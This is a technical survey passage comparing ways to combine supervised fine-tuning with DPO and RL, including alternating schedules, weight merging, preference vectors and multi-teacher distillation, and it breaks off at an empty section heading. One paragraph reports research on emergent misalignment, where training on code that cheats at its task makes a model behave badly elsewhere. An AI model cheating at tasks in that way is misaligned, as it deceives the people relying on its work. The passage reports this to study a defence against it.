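With equal weights on the DPO and SFT losses, the average loss is lowest at θ = −5. Training starts at θ = 0. A long DPO stage lowers θ below −10, and an equally long SFT stage then raises it above 0, where the average loss is at least 0.25 above its minimum.

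In this example, lowering either loss always raises the other, so every value of θ is on the Pareto front, including the lopsided trade-off where sequential training ends. The SFT stage also passes through θ = −5 on its way up, so stopping it there would have given the best average. The theorem therefore shows only that two long stages of equal length can miss a chosen balance. It leaves open whether stages of well-chosen length would miss it too.

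Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that they built the two objectives to conflict. They looked for similar conflicts in their real datasets by matching the most similar prompts and comparing the answers. Some matched prompts had very different answers, but the prompts were mostly similar in sentence structure rather than meaning, so this is weak evidence of real conflict. The proof also puts DPO first, which fits a company that fine-tunes an already aligned model on its own data but reverses the usual order.

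### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Mixing the two losses at every step would reach the chosen balance, but each step would have to compute both losses and hold both computations in memory. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that reduce this overhead by updating on one loss at a time.

ALRIGHT tosses a weighted coin before each step. With probability λ it draws a batch of preference pairs and makes a DPO update, and otherwise it draws a batch of demonstrations and makes an SFT update. If λ is 0.25, about a quarter of the steps are DPO steps. The average update is the same as for the mixed loss:

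λ · (DPO gradient) + (1 − λ) · (SFT gradient)

In the simplified model, with steps of size proportional to 1/√T, ALRIGHT's expected gap to the best mixed loss after T steps is provably at most a constant times log T/√T. Going from 10,000 steps to a million shrinks that bound nearly sevenfold. The proof requires both losses to be convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), which is true of the simplified model but not of a full neural network. The proof treats ALRIGHT as a noisy version of mixing, so it gives no reason to expect better results from alternating than from mixing, though alternating takes less computation.

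MAXRIGHT replaces the coin with a measurement. It compares

λ · (current DPO loss − best DPO loss) with (1 − λ) · (current SFT loss − best SFT loss)

and updates on whichever is larger. Suppose the DPO loss is 0.5 and its best value is 0.1, while the SFT loss is 1.4 and its best value is 1.2. At λ = 0.5, the weighted gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the next update is a DPO update. At λ = 0.25 they are 0.1 and 0.15, so the next update is an SFT update. The best values come from separate runs on each objective alone, which a developer can reuse for every λ.

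Checking both losses at every step would bring back much of the extra computation that mixing requires, so the practical version checks them only every few steps. The main comparisons used an interval of 10. With an interval of 1, training stayed close to the chosen balance but ran slowly. Long intervals make alternating training more like training in stages. With an interval of 1,000, the model swung back and forth between the objectives and ended far from the chosen balance.

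### Tests on Pythia and Llama

The team tested these methods on Pythia-1B and Llama-3-8B, using LoRA for both. The demonstrations were 24,000 instruction-following examples written by GPT-4, and the preference pairs came from HH-RLHF.

On Pythia-1B, the team ran sequential training in both orders, and the last stage dominated each time. With DPO first, the final models leaned toward the SFT objective even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. With SFT first, the sequential models did better on the DPO loss than the joint ones, but generally had a worse trade-off between the two losses. Mixing gave similar losses to the alternating methods, but took over 50 percent longer than sequential training and raised GPU utilization by more than 35 percent. Part of the extra time goes to additional training, because each mixed step processes a batch of each kind.

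For Llama-3-8B, the sequential runs put SFT first. The team measured general knowledge with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For the win rate, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those people chose in the HH-RLHF test data. The second column gives the number of SFT and DPO passes in the sequential run and the matching λ for the other methods.

| Measure (%) | SFT + DPO passes (λ) | Sequential | Mixing | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
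|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3 + 1 (0.25) | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU | 2 + 2 (0.5) | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU | 1 + 3 (0.75) | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |
| Win rate | 3 + 1 (0.25) | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate | 2 + 2 (0.5) | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate | 1 + 3 (0.75) | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |

The joint methods won by 19 to 31 points on win rate. On MMLU, they were ahead in six of nine comparisons and behind in three, and their biggest gain was under 3 points.

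Forgetting does not obviously explain the win rates. DPO was the final stage in these runs, so forgetting should have hurt what the model learned from the demonstrations, whereas win rates seem to measure preferences. The judge may have liked answers in the style of the GPT-4 demonstrations, and the DPO stage may have pulled the model away from that style. The comparison also favored the joint methods, because their runs stopped when they reached a reference Pareto front from an earlier ALRIGHT run, while the sequential runs had no stopping rule. Some of the gap may therefore come from overtraining in the sequential runs.

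These experiments also don't show that joint training works without a supervised stage. The DPO loss needs a reference model, which the team made for Llama by running SFT on the demonstrations for four passes. If that run is counted, along with the two runs that find the best losses and the run that supplies the stopping rule, joint training takes more compute than the comparison of single runs suggests.

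### Protecting alignment during supervised training

In most of this research, preference or RL training threatens supervised skills. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, examined the opposite danger. Supervised training on code that cheats at its task can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. Kolář trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a cheating task with

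loss = SFT loss + 0.1 · DPO loss

at every step. In Fernando and colleagues' convention, this corresponds to a λ of about 0.09. The DPO pairs came from the model's own output. A prompt had the model review its answers for ethical problems, and each answer that failed the review became the rejected half of a pair, with an acceptable alternative as the chosen half. A copy of the model from before training served as the reference.

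Kolář then used a larger Qwen3 model to score the trained model's answers to 24 harmless questions. The average over five runs was 91 with the mixed loss and 85 with no protection, and the model learned the cheating task equally well either way. The mixed loss made training about 3 percent longer, far less than the overhead of mixing on Pythia-1B, so the overhead evidently depends heavily on the setup. Attempts to get the same protection from a supervised loss alone, with no rejected answers, failed.

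The gain is modest, and another technique in the comparison, which steers the model's internal representations, scored 90. Kolář also applied the method to models that the cheating task had already damaged, and it restored their alignment from every checkpoint. So in this case, at least, the model didn't need protection throughout supervised training.

### Unified training: demonstrations and RL samples in one loss

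Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, proposed a more thorough merger. They use a form of RL, MaxRL, that amounts to supervised training on the model's own successful answers. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, each right answer gets a weight of 4 (1 divided by the success rate of 0.25), and each wrong answer gets 0. Averaging over the eight attempts gives the ordinary SFT update on the two right answers.

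Pretraining text, demonstrations and RL samples then all fit the same loss:

loss = −average over tokens of (weight · log-probability of the token)

Tokens in the prompt get a weight of 0 and tokens in a demonstration get 1. A single trainer draws examples from a buffer that holds every kind of data, while another process keeps adding new samples from a recent copy of the model. The balance between SFT and RL depends on each source's share of the tokens, not on a coefficient between two losses. Training in stages is the special case in which one source at a time supplies all the tokens.

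The loss has no negative weights, so it can't lower the probability of a rejected answer as DPO does. Preferences would have to be expressed as scores between 0 and 1 on the model's samples. The theory allows such scores, but the main experiments use right-or-wrong rewards.

Song and colleagues first trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on reasoning puzzles. Staged runs followed the usual sequence of pretraining, midtraining (further training on curated text, here worked solutions to puzzles) and RL, while mixed runs added the worked solutions to late pretraining and to RL. The best mixed runs ended with higher accuracy than the best staged runs, and also did better on puzzles larger than any in training. However, staged training was more accurate at intermediate compute budgets, and on the basic puzzles it was also more accurate before RL. The mixed runs overtook it only after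 RL, so choosing a model by its accuracy at the end of the supervised phase would have meant choosing the one that finished lower.

In a second experiment, they trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model on math problems with RL and replaced up to 5 percent of the tokens with text from a broad midtraining corpus. Math accuracy fell very slightly as that share grew. In the mixed runs, the loss on held-out midtraining text fell below its level before RL, whereas it rose in the staged run, which had trained on the same corpus before RL. The mixed models were initially worse at coding than the staged one, but after all the models had RL on coding, the mixed ones were more accurate on both coding tests.

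They also tried a stronger KL penalty instead of mixing in text. It slowed the rise in held-out loss, but the strongest penalty substantially lowered math accuracy, and no setting matched mixing overall. Ouyang and colleagues had found similar results when they raised the KL coefficient β for InstructGPT.

These models are very small by current standards, and most runs had a single RL task. The fixed data was general text and worked solutions, with no conversations like those in a typical SFT set. The results are evidence for rehearsing old data during RL, but they provide little evidence on whether a chat model should learn from demonstrations and preferences together.

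### Reasoning models that did worse with mixing

Studies of RL on math problems provide the clearest evidence against simply adding the losses. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Two-Stage Training*, trained three models on about 8,500 harder problems from the MATH dataset, with DeepSeek-R1's solutions as demonstrations and GRPO as the RL algorithm. The table gives average accuracy on five math tests.

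| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 27.9 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| RL alone | 32.2 | 21.8 | 42.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 32.2 | 18.9 | 45.5 |
| SFT + RL, fixed weight | 29.4 | 20.0 | 40.1 |
| SFT + RL, changing weights (CHORD) | 32.5 | 20.8 | 45.9 |
| BRIDGE | 36.0 | 24.7 | 49.9 |

On all three models, the fixed-weight sum scored above SFT alone and below RL alone. Training in stages did better than the sum on the two Qwen models and worse on the Llama model, where a supervised stage hurt the final result.

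The staged models improved at math but got worse at other tasks. After SFT and then RL on math, the smaller Qwen model's score fell from 33.0 to 23.9 on LiveCodeBench and from 32.3 to 25.8 on a graduate-level science test. RL alone left the coding score almost unchanged and raised the science score to 38.4. This fits the evidence that supervised stages overwrite more of a model's existing abilities than RL does.

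BRIDGE, Chen and colleagues' own method, also adds the two gradients, but trains a second component to make the supervised part useful. A small LoRA module sits on top of the main model and acts as a teacher. Each step works as follows:

1. The main model takes a step on (1 − λ) · SFT + λ · RL.
2. A spare copy of the main model takes a step on RL alone.
3. The teacher module adjusts its weights to raise a combination of the SFT objective and the "cooperative gain", the reward of the jointly trained model minus the reward of the RL-only copy.

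If the joint model earns an average reward of 0.52 and the RL-only copy earns 0.50, the gain is 0.02. If the supervised data interferes, the gain is negative, and the teacher's update counteracts the interference. Without the teacher's update, the 8-billion-parameter model's average fell from 49.9 to 40.3, almost exactly the score of the plain sum. Both runs used the same supervised data and RL objective, so the difference came almost entirely from how they were combined.

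BRIDGE's lead over staged training is less secure than it looks from the averages. On the largest model, it beat SFT followed by RL by 4.4 points on average, but 3.5 of those points came from the AMC 2023 competition, where BRIDGE solved 28 of 40 problems and the staged model solved 21. The staged model led by 1.4 points on MATH-500, while BRIDGE led by 4.4 on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. BRIDGE trained faster than the staged method on both Qwen models the team timed, but it needed more memory for the spare copy.

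A better supervised stage can also change the ranking. *Learning While Staying Curious* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary SFT makes a model overconfident in the demonstrated tokens, which leaves RL fewer alternatives to explore. Its method, CurioSFT, adds a term to the SFT loss that pulls the model toward the token probabilities of a slowly updated copy of itself, after flattening them with a higher temperature. The flattening is strong where the copy is already uncertain, often at words such as "wait" that open a new line of reasoning, and weak at names and numbers, where variety would produce errors.

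In the CurioSFT experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 46,000 math problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions. Averaged over six math tests, CurioSFT followed by RL scored 58.7, and ordinary SFT followed by RL scored 53.7. Three single-stage methods that feed demonstrations into RL scored 52.1, 53.6 and 54.8, and RL alone scored 47.3. Only one single-stage method beat ordinary SFT followed by RL, so much of the reported advantage of hybrids over staging may depend on how good the supervised stage is. CurioSFT also led on two other models, though by only 2.0 to 2.3 points over ordinary SFT followed by RL.

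The explanation based on variety is less convincing than the scores. Another supervised method, PSFT, had almost the same variety as ordinary SFT, measured by token entropy (0.32 against 0.31), yet scored 56.8 after RL. A third, GEM, had twice as much variety as either and scored 56.2. Limiting how far SFT moves the model, as PSFT does, may matter as much as preserving variety. The experiment is also only limited evidence about mixing, because none of the three hybrids simply adds an SFT loss on whole demonstrations to the RL loss. Two put the demonstrations inside the RL objective. Jiang and colleagues describe the third, Prefix-RFT, as applying an SFT loss to the opening of a demonstration and an RL loss to the model's own continuation.

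### Why the weighting decides the outcome

Fernando and colleagues wanted a model that did well on both objectives, and they evaluated it on both. In the reasoning studies, the demonstrations served only to raise accuracy on the problems already used for RL training. A weighted sum is a compromise between the two objectives, which usually gives a worse result when the developer values only one of them. In that case, the weight on the demonstrations has to be large enough for the model to learn from them but small enough to let it depart from them.

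Choosing that weight is hard partly because the losses have different scales. At the start of DPO with β = 0.1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability has magnitude 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The SFT loss has a gradient of magnitude 1 with respect to the log-probability of a demonstrated answer, so with equal weights (λ = 0.5) the SFT gradient is 20 times as large. Averaging over tokens, as Yuan does, changes the ratio again. A weight that works in one paper may therefore be far off in another.

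RL and DPO also combine awkwardly. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, point out that DPO computes one quantity for a whole answer, while GRPO works token by token and limits the size of each token's update. The two gradients can differ greatly in size, and a developer has to tune the coefficient between them at length. Their method, FEST, runs GRPO on a large set of problems with known answers and adds a DPO-like loss on just 128 demonstrations, with the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. The gradient of that added loss is a weight multiplied by two pushes, one raising the demonstration and one lowering the attempt:

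weight = β · σ( β · (log-ratio of the attempt − log-ratio of the demonstration) )

The weight shrinks as the model comes to favor the demonstration. With β = 0.05, it starts at 0.025. Once the demonstration's log-ratio is 60 above the attempt's, which is plausible for answers thousands of tokens long, the weight is about 0.0024, a tenth of its starting value. In the version that scored better, Yan and colleagues split the loss into its two parts and used GRPO for the second, which removes the mismatch in scale.

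Their tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter math model separate the effect of the schedule from that of the demonstrations:

| Training | Average accuracy on six math tests |
|---|---|
| RL alone | 39.8 |
| SFT + RL, fixed weight, full set of demonstrations | 37.3 |
| SFT + RL, shrinking weight, 128 demonstrations | 39.9 |
| FEST, with the model's own attempts as rejected answers | 42.4 |

The fixed weight again did worse than RL alone, even with far more demonstrations. A shrinking weight removed the harm but did no better than RL alone. Results improved only when the loss also included the model's own attempts. Repeated runs of the same test varied by about 1 point, so the first and third rows are effectively equal.

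Some methods set the weight based on the model's performance, much as MAXRIGHT does. Jiang and colleagues describe one that uses RL while the model's attempts succeed often enough and switches to SFT when they don't, and another that applies SFT only to the hardest questions. With 128 demonstrations, Yan and colleagues measured 38.8 for the first and 40.5 for the second, neither clearly different from RL alone. Both methods assume a supply of demonstrations for whatever the model fails at, so having only 128 was a hard test for them. Yan and colleagues also found that RL alone improved so much when they raised its learning rate fivefold that it matched the second method trained on the full set of demonstrations. Some published gains from mixing may therefore come from comparing against poorly tuned RL.

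Song and colleagues also found that timing mattered, although their loss has no separate coefficient. They compared four schedules that all used midtraining text for 0.5 percent of the tokens on average. Stopping the text halfway through RL gave better coding accuracy than a constant share, but the model kept less of its improvement on the midtraining text. Math scores barely changed. When they tried separate SFT-style and RL losses with a fixed coefficient, that version often did better on one of the three puzzle tests and worse on the other two, and the best coefficient varied by configuration.

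## The case for training in parallel and combining the results

Parallel training lets the developer choose the balance between demonstrations and preferences after training, whereas a joint run requires that choice in advance. The developer trains one copy of the starting model on demonstrations and another on preference pairs, then combines them. Because each run changes its own copy, neither can overwrite what the model learned in the other, though combining the copies may still damage it. Merging weights takes seconds, so the developer can easily try another balance.

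### Adding weight changes

If the starting weights are θ₀ and a copy ends its training at θ₁, its change is δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. The simplest merges combine the changes of both copies:

merged weights = θ₀ + α · (δ₁ + δ₂)

With α = 1, the merge adds the changes from both training runs, which researchers call task arithmetic. With α = ½, it averages the two models. Both methods rely on each change still working when combined with the other.

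Suppose a model has four weights that all start at 0. The supervised copy's skill comes from changes to weights 1 and 3, and the preference copy's skill comes from changes to weights 2 and 4. Each copy's other two weights also changed during training, but this didn't affect its performance.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the SFT copy | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
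| Change in the preference copy | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Added | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Averaged | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TIES, keeping the largest half | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Adding leaves every important weight at roughly half the value its copy needed, and averaging leaves it at about a quarter. The idle changes in one copy cancel the useful changes in the other. TIES, a widely used merging method, tries to prevent this in three steps:

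1. In each copy, keep only the largest changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, pick one sign, positive or negative, from the changes that are left.
3. Average the remaining changes that have that sign.

In the example, pruning removes exactly the idle changes, so the merged model keeps every change that either copy relied on. Pruning can't help when both copies rely on changes to the same weight. If the preference copy relied on a change of −0.5 in weight 3, adding the changes would put that weight at 0.1, which works for neither copy. TIES in its usual form keeps the sign with the larger total, so it would set the weight to 0.6 and discard the preference copy's change.

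A second weakness of merging is that the preference copy is trained without the side effects of supervised training, so it can't learn to correct them, as a later stage in a sequence can. In the earlier two-weight example, the preference loss was already zero at the start, so training a copy on it alone would not change the weights, and the merged model would be no better on preferences than the supervised copy.

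### PAFT: supervised and preference training side by side

In *PAFT*, Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of parallel SFT and preference training. Starting from the pretrained Mistral 7B, they trained one LoRA adapter with SFT on 200,000 UltraChat conversations and another with DPO on UltraFeedback, so the DPO adapter had no supervised stage. They then merged the two adapters into the pretrained model in five ways, and repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B.

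Most entries in the DPO adapter's weight change were close to zero, but the SFT adapter had changed nearly everything. To make the SFT change sparse too, they added an L1 penalty to its loss:

sparse SFT loss = SFT loss + λ · (sum of the absolute values of all weight changes)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty, set to 0.0001 or 0.001, not the balance between demonstrations and preferences. The penalty pulls every change toward zero with the same force, however small the change already is, so only changes that lower the SFT loss substantially remain. More than 90 percent of the entries ended up near zero. TIES prunes small changes after training, whereas the L1 penalty trains the SFT copy to work without them.

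The table shows average accuracy on six tests: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues), MMLU, TruthfulQA, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and GSM8K (school math).

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.6085 | 0.6223 |
| SFT alone | 0.6065 | 0.6251 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.6347 | 0.5877 |
| Sparse SFT, then DPO | 0.6387 | 0.5893 |
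| Parallel, ordinary SFT, changes added | 0.6474 | 0.6584 |
| Parallel, ordinary SFT, TIES | 0.5893 | 0.6113 |
| Parallel, sparse SFT, changes added | 0.6495 | 0.6630 |
| Parallel, sparse SFT, TIES | 0.6524 | 0.6602 |

The best Mistral merge scored 0.6524, against 0.6387 for the better of the two training sequences. Pentyala and colleagues attribute the gap to forgetting, arguing that DPO as a second stage discards much of what the model learned from SFT. Their own scores make this hard to accept, because Mistral scored slightly lower after SFT alone than it did when pretrained, so there was no average gain on these tests for DPO to erase.

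The gap on Llama is much wider, about 7 points, but the sequential baseline looks broken. It scored well below the pretrained model, and its GSM8K accuracy dropped from 0.459 to 0.366. All the adapters used the training settings of Zephyr, a recipe developed for Mistral, and those settings may not have suited a second stage of training on Llama.

The six tests score answers as right or wrong, so they don't measure which of two replies a person or judge model would prefer. A merged model could lose most of what DPO taught about helpfulness or tone and still get the same scores. Pentyala and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, where a 7-billion-parameter merged model reached a length-corrected win rate of 30.6 percent, but they built that model on a different base and did not run a sequential version for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that parallel training can preserve knowledge and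 reasoning scores, but gives little evidence about whether it preserves learned preferences.

The L1 penalty matters mainly for TIES. Without it, TIES lost 6 points on Mistral, probably because the SFT change was spread over so many weights that keeping only the largest ones removed useful parts. When the changes were added together, the penalty changed the score by less than half a point. With ORPO in place of DPO, ordinary SFT did slightly better than sparse SFT under three of the five merging methods.

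A merged model is also awkward to maintain. If it fails on some kind of request after release, further SFT may cause the forgetting that parallel training was supposed to avoid. The alternative is to train another copy on the failures and merge again.

### Why preference changes overlap less

Pentyala and colleagues could not explain why DPO produced sparse changes. In October 2026, Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, offered an explanation based on the DPO gradient. At the start of training, each preference pair pushes the weights in the direction

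β · ( ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) )

The chosen and rejected answers usually share many words, especially near the beginning, and whatever they share cancels when DPO subtracts one gradient from the other. If the chosen answer's gradient on three weights is (5.0, 2.0, 0.4) and the rejected answer's is (5.0, 2.1, −0.6), the difference is (0, −0.1, 1.0), so DPO changes mostly the third weight. SFT on the chosen answer would change all three, the first most.

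Sasaki and Sato checked this on five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. More than 90 percent of the entries in the DPO direction were near zero in every model, compared with 4 to 20 percent for SFT.

The DPO loss also concentrates on a minority of pairs, because a pair contributes almost nothing once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. After three passes through 1,000 pairs, the most influential tenth of pairs accounted for 52 percent of the total weight in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44 percent in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

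To test whether sparsity helps merging, they trained copies of GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, on two halves of HH-RLHF, one with judgments of helpfulness and the other with judgments of harmlessness. They added the two changes, chose the scale α on separate data, and measured how much each task's score fell relative to the copy trained on that task alone.

| Changes merged | Loss on the first task, DPO | Loss on the first task, SFT | Loss on the second task, DPO | Loss on the second task, SFT |
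|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.027 | 0.110 | 0.026 | 0.102 |
| Helpfulness and UltraFeedback | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.030 |

DPO copies lost between a quarter and a half as much as SFT copies. This advantage is smaller than expected from the gradients, where DPO had reduced the measured interference between tasks by a factor of 11 to 35. Sasaki and Sato conclude that merged performance depends on more than overlap.

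The merging test used one small, old model, and it merged DPO copies with each other and SFT copies with each other, not one SFT copy with one DPO copy as PAFT does. Sasaki and Sato also point out that the explanation has a limit, because if the chosen and rejected answers have little text in common, little cancels and the sparsity may disappear.

### Preference vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness

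If DPO changes merge well, a developer could train one copy for each preference and set the balance between them afterward. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, did this for helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict because refusing a request is usually safe and rarely useful. Starting from one SFT model, they trained four copies with DPO. One learned to prefer helpful answers and one learned to prefer harmless ones. The other two trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, so they learned to prefer unhelpful and harmful answers. Subtraction then gives a preference vector for each goal:

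helpfulness vector = (weights of the helpful copy) − (weights of the unhelpful copy)

The final model is the SFT model plus η₁ times the helpfulness vector plus η₂ times the harmlessness vector. Changing η₁ or η₂ shifts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without further training. Both measured qualities changed smoothly as Liang and colleagues varied each coefficient from −1 to 1.

The swapped copies appear to add information, since the unhelpful change is not exactly the helpful change in reverse. The cosine similarity between the two was between −0.47 and −0.71, and an exact reversal would give −1. For Llama-3.1-8B, using both copies instead of only the positive one raised the harmlessness score from 1.27 to 3.25 and the helpfulness score from 1.45 to 2.00. Some of this gain may come from size, since subtracting two partly opposite changes gives a larger one.

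The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B covers the merged model and three other methods. Reward Soup also merges copies of a model, but trains each copy with PPO on a different reward model. Safe-RLHF maximizes helpfulness under a limit on harm in a single RL run. BFPO uses a single DPO-like loss that ranks answers on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Separate preference models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. The refusal rate is the share of harmless factual questions that the model declined to answer.

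| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal rate (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9 | 31 |
| Safe-RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2 | 19 |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1 | 4 |

Human raters agreed with the main pattern. They ranked the preference-vector model's answers above the competing ones 78 percent of the time on helpfulness, while Reward Soup did best on harmlessness, with 59 percent against the preference-vector model's 52. The comparison with BFPO is the most informative about parallel training because both methods are built on DPO. Training separate copies produced better results than BFPO on both goals but took four times as much training. The RL methods were safer but refused more harmless questions.

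Adding more vectors brought back some interference. Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and emotionally supportive answers to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored higher than the SFT model on all four preferences, but its helpfulness fell from 1.39 with two vectors to 1.01 with four, and its harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.67.

### Merged and mixed reinforcement learning

Changes from RL also merge more easily than changes from supervised training. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models on math, science, logic and code in four ways: a specialist for each task, training on all the data mixed together, training on one task after another, and training separate copies and then merging them. The table gives the change in average accuracy on six tests, relative to the starting model. The specialists' figures count each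 specialist only on its own task.

| Training | SFT, 1.5B model | RL, 1.5B model | SFT, 7B model | RL, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | +5.5 | +9.3 | +3.8 | +6.5 |
| Mixed data | +5.2 | +8.9 | +4.7 | +5.6 |
| One stage per task | −8.3 | +10.2 | −11.7 | +7.5 |
| Merged by adding the changes | −9.2 | +6.6 | −16.4 | +3.3 |
| Merged with TIES | not reported | +8.0 | not reported | +5.1 |
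| Merged by adding, then briefly retrained | not reported | +10.7 | not reported | +8.0 |

For SFT, both merging and training in sequence left the models worse than they were before this training, while mixing the data worked, so developers who split supervised data by task have good reason to mix it instead.

Zhu and colleagues report that merging by addition preserved about 95 percent of the RL specialists' performance and 66 percent of the SFT specialists'. These percentages include accuracy that the starting model already had. The merged RL model kept about 70 percent of the gains from training at 1.5 billion parameters and half at 7 billion.

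Their explanation resembles the one for DPO. GRPO's relative scores sum to zero within each group, so with one right and one wrong answer, the update is proportional to the right answer's gradient minus the wrong one's, and anything the two gradients share cancels. In the LoRA runs they measured, the RL changes had an average length of about 0.03, against 7.4 for SFT, and RL changes for different tasks were almost perpendicular.

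Plain merging still did worse than training with RL in stages. Merging did slightly better only after a short extra round of training on 5 percent of the data, which let the tasks adjust to one another. These results support sequential RL about as strongly as they support parallel RL.

*To Mix or To Merge* found that parallel RL also takes more GPU hours than mixed RL. Training the five specialists took almost all of the parallel hours, and combining them by on-policy distillation took only about 8 percent. The same experiments compared several ways of combining the specialists. Over nine tests, the model averaged 48.0 after SFT.

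| Method | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|
| Specialists, weights averaged | 53.7 |
| Specialists, changes added | 60.2 |
| Specialists, TIES | 61.0 |
| Specialists, on-policy distillation | 61.6 |
| One mixed run | 61.2 |

Averaging did worst, probably because it shrinks each specialist's change to a fifth of its size. The other methods differed by little more than a point. When the researchers cut each specialist's training from 400 steps to 200, so that both approaches used a similar amount of computation, the mixed run scored about 4 points higher.

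A merged model sometimes beats a specialist at the specialist's own task, which suggests that the specialists learn complementary things. Merging the coding specialist into the math one raised AIME 2024 accuracy from 77.7 to 80.3. But a merge centered on coding lost 4.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench. A developer who merges weights can control the resulting mixture only by adjusting the coefficients.

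### Distillation from several teachers

Several large developers now combine specialists by on-policy distillation instead. It uses only the specialists' token probabilities, so it doesn't matter whether their weight changes are compatible. Each update works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt from one domain.
2. The teacher for that domain reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token.
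3. Training raises the tokens that the teacher finds more probable than the student does and lowers the others.

For a token to which the student gave probability p and the teacher gave probability q, the training signal is

a = log q − log p

and the loss is −average of a · log p, with a held fixed during the update. If p = 0.4 and q = 0.1, the signal is log 0.25 = −1.39, and the token becomes less likely. If p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, the signal is log 3 = +1.10, and it becomes more likely. The signal is zero once the two models agree. Unlike GRPO, distillation judges each token separately, so it usually needs far fewer samples.

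On average, these updates minimize the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ teacher), which mainly penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not. The student trains on its own text, so it also gets practice with its own mistakes, which Hua and colleagues found lacking in SFT.

A signal that covers only the sampled token has a weakness that Zhang points out. A negative value makes the token less likely but doesn't indicate what should replace it. The teacher can instead supply probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Suppose the student gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The loss at that position is then

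0.4 · log(0.4/0.1) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.6) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.3) = 0.45

and its gradient moves probability toward the second token even if the student never sampled it. Zhang's survey links DeepSeek-V4 to this full-vocabulary form. It is more expensive, because the teacher has to return tens of thousands of probabilities per position instead of one.

Zhipu used the sampled-token form for GLM-5's final stage, with the earlier checkpoints as teachers. It kept the GRPO loss but replaced each answer's score relative to its group with the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. Each teacher's prompts came from its own RL data. Since this signal does not require comparing answers, the student generated one answer per prompt instead of 32, and each update covered 1,024 prompts.

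Yang and colleagues used nearly the same loss in the middle of Nemotron-Cascade 2's training and, unlike Zhipu, reported its effect on scores. They used three teachers, all descended from the same SFT model:

- The SFT model itself taught math.
- A copy that had gone through RLHF straight after SFT taught chat.
- A checkpoint from the preceding RL stages taught instruction following, tool use and science.

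They also ignored tokens whose probability differed more than twofold between the software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model, because small numerical differences between the two can destabilize training.

Training converged in 40 to 50 steps. In training on math alone, distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 steps, matching the teacher, while GRPO reached 91.0 after 25. On the hard prompts of a newer version of ArenaHard, distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, while RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 in 160. On creative writing, both methods finished at about 71.

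These step counts understate the training that distillation requires because they leave out the steps used to train the teachers. The chat teacher needed its own RLHF run, so a developer who wanted only a better chat model would save nothing by distilling from it. Distillation does save training when the teachers already exist, as in a pipeline that keeps a checkpoint after every stage.

The same procedure can repair damage from supervised training. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents lowered its IFEval score from 85 to 79. Distillation from the earlier model on unrelated prompts brought the score back to 83.

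*To Mix or To Merge* suggests that large developers favor distillation over TIES, despite a gain of only half a point, because it is more flexible. With distillation, they can change the weight of each teacher, add prompts in a weak domain or adjust the schedule during the run. TIES has little to adjust beyond a pruning threshold and some coefficients, but it needs no training prompts and no GPU time.

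### What distillation still forgets

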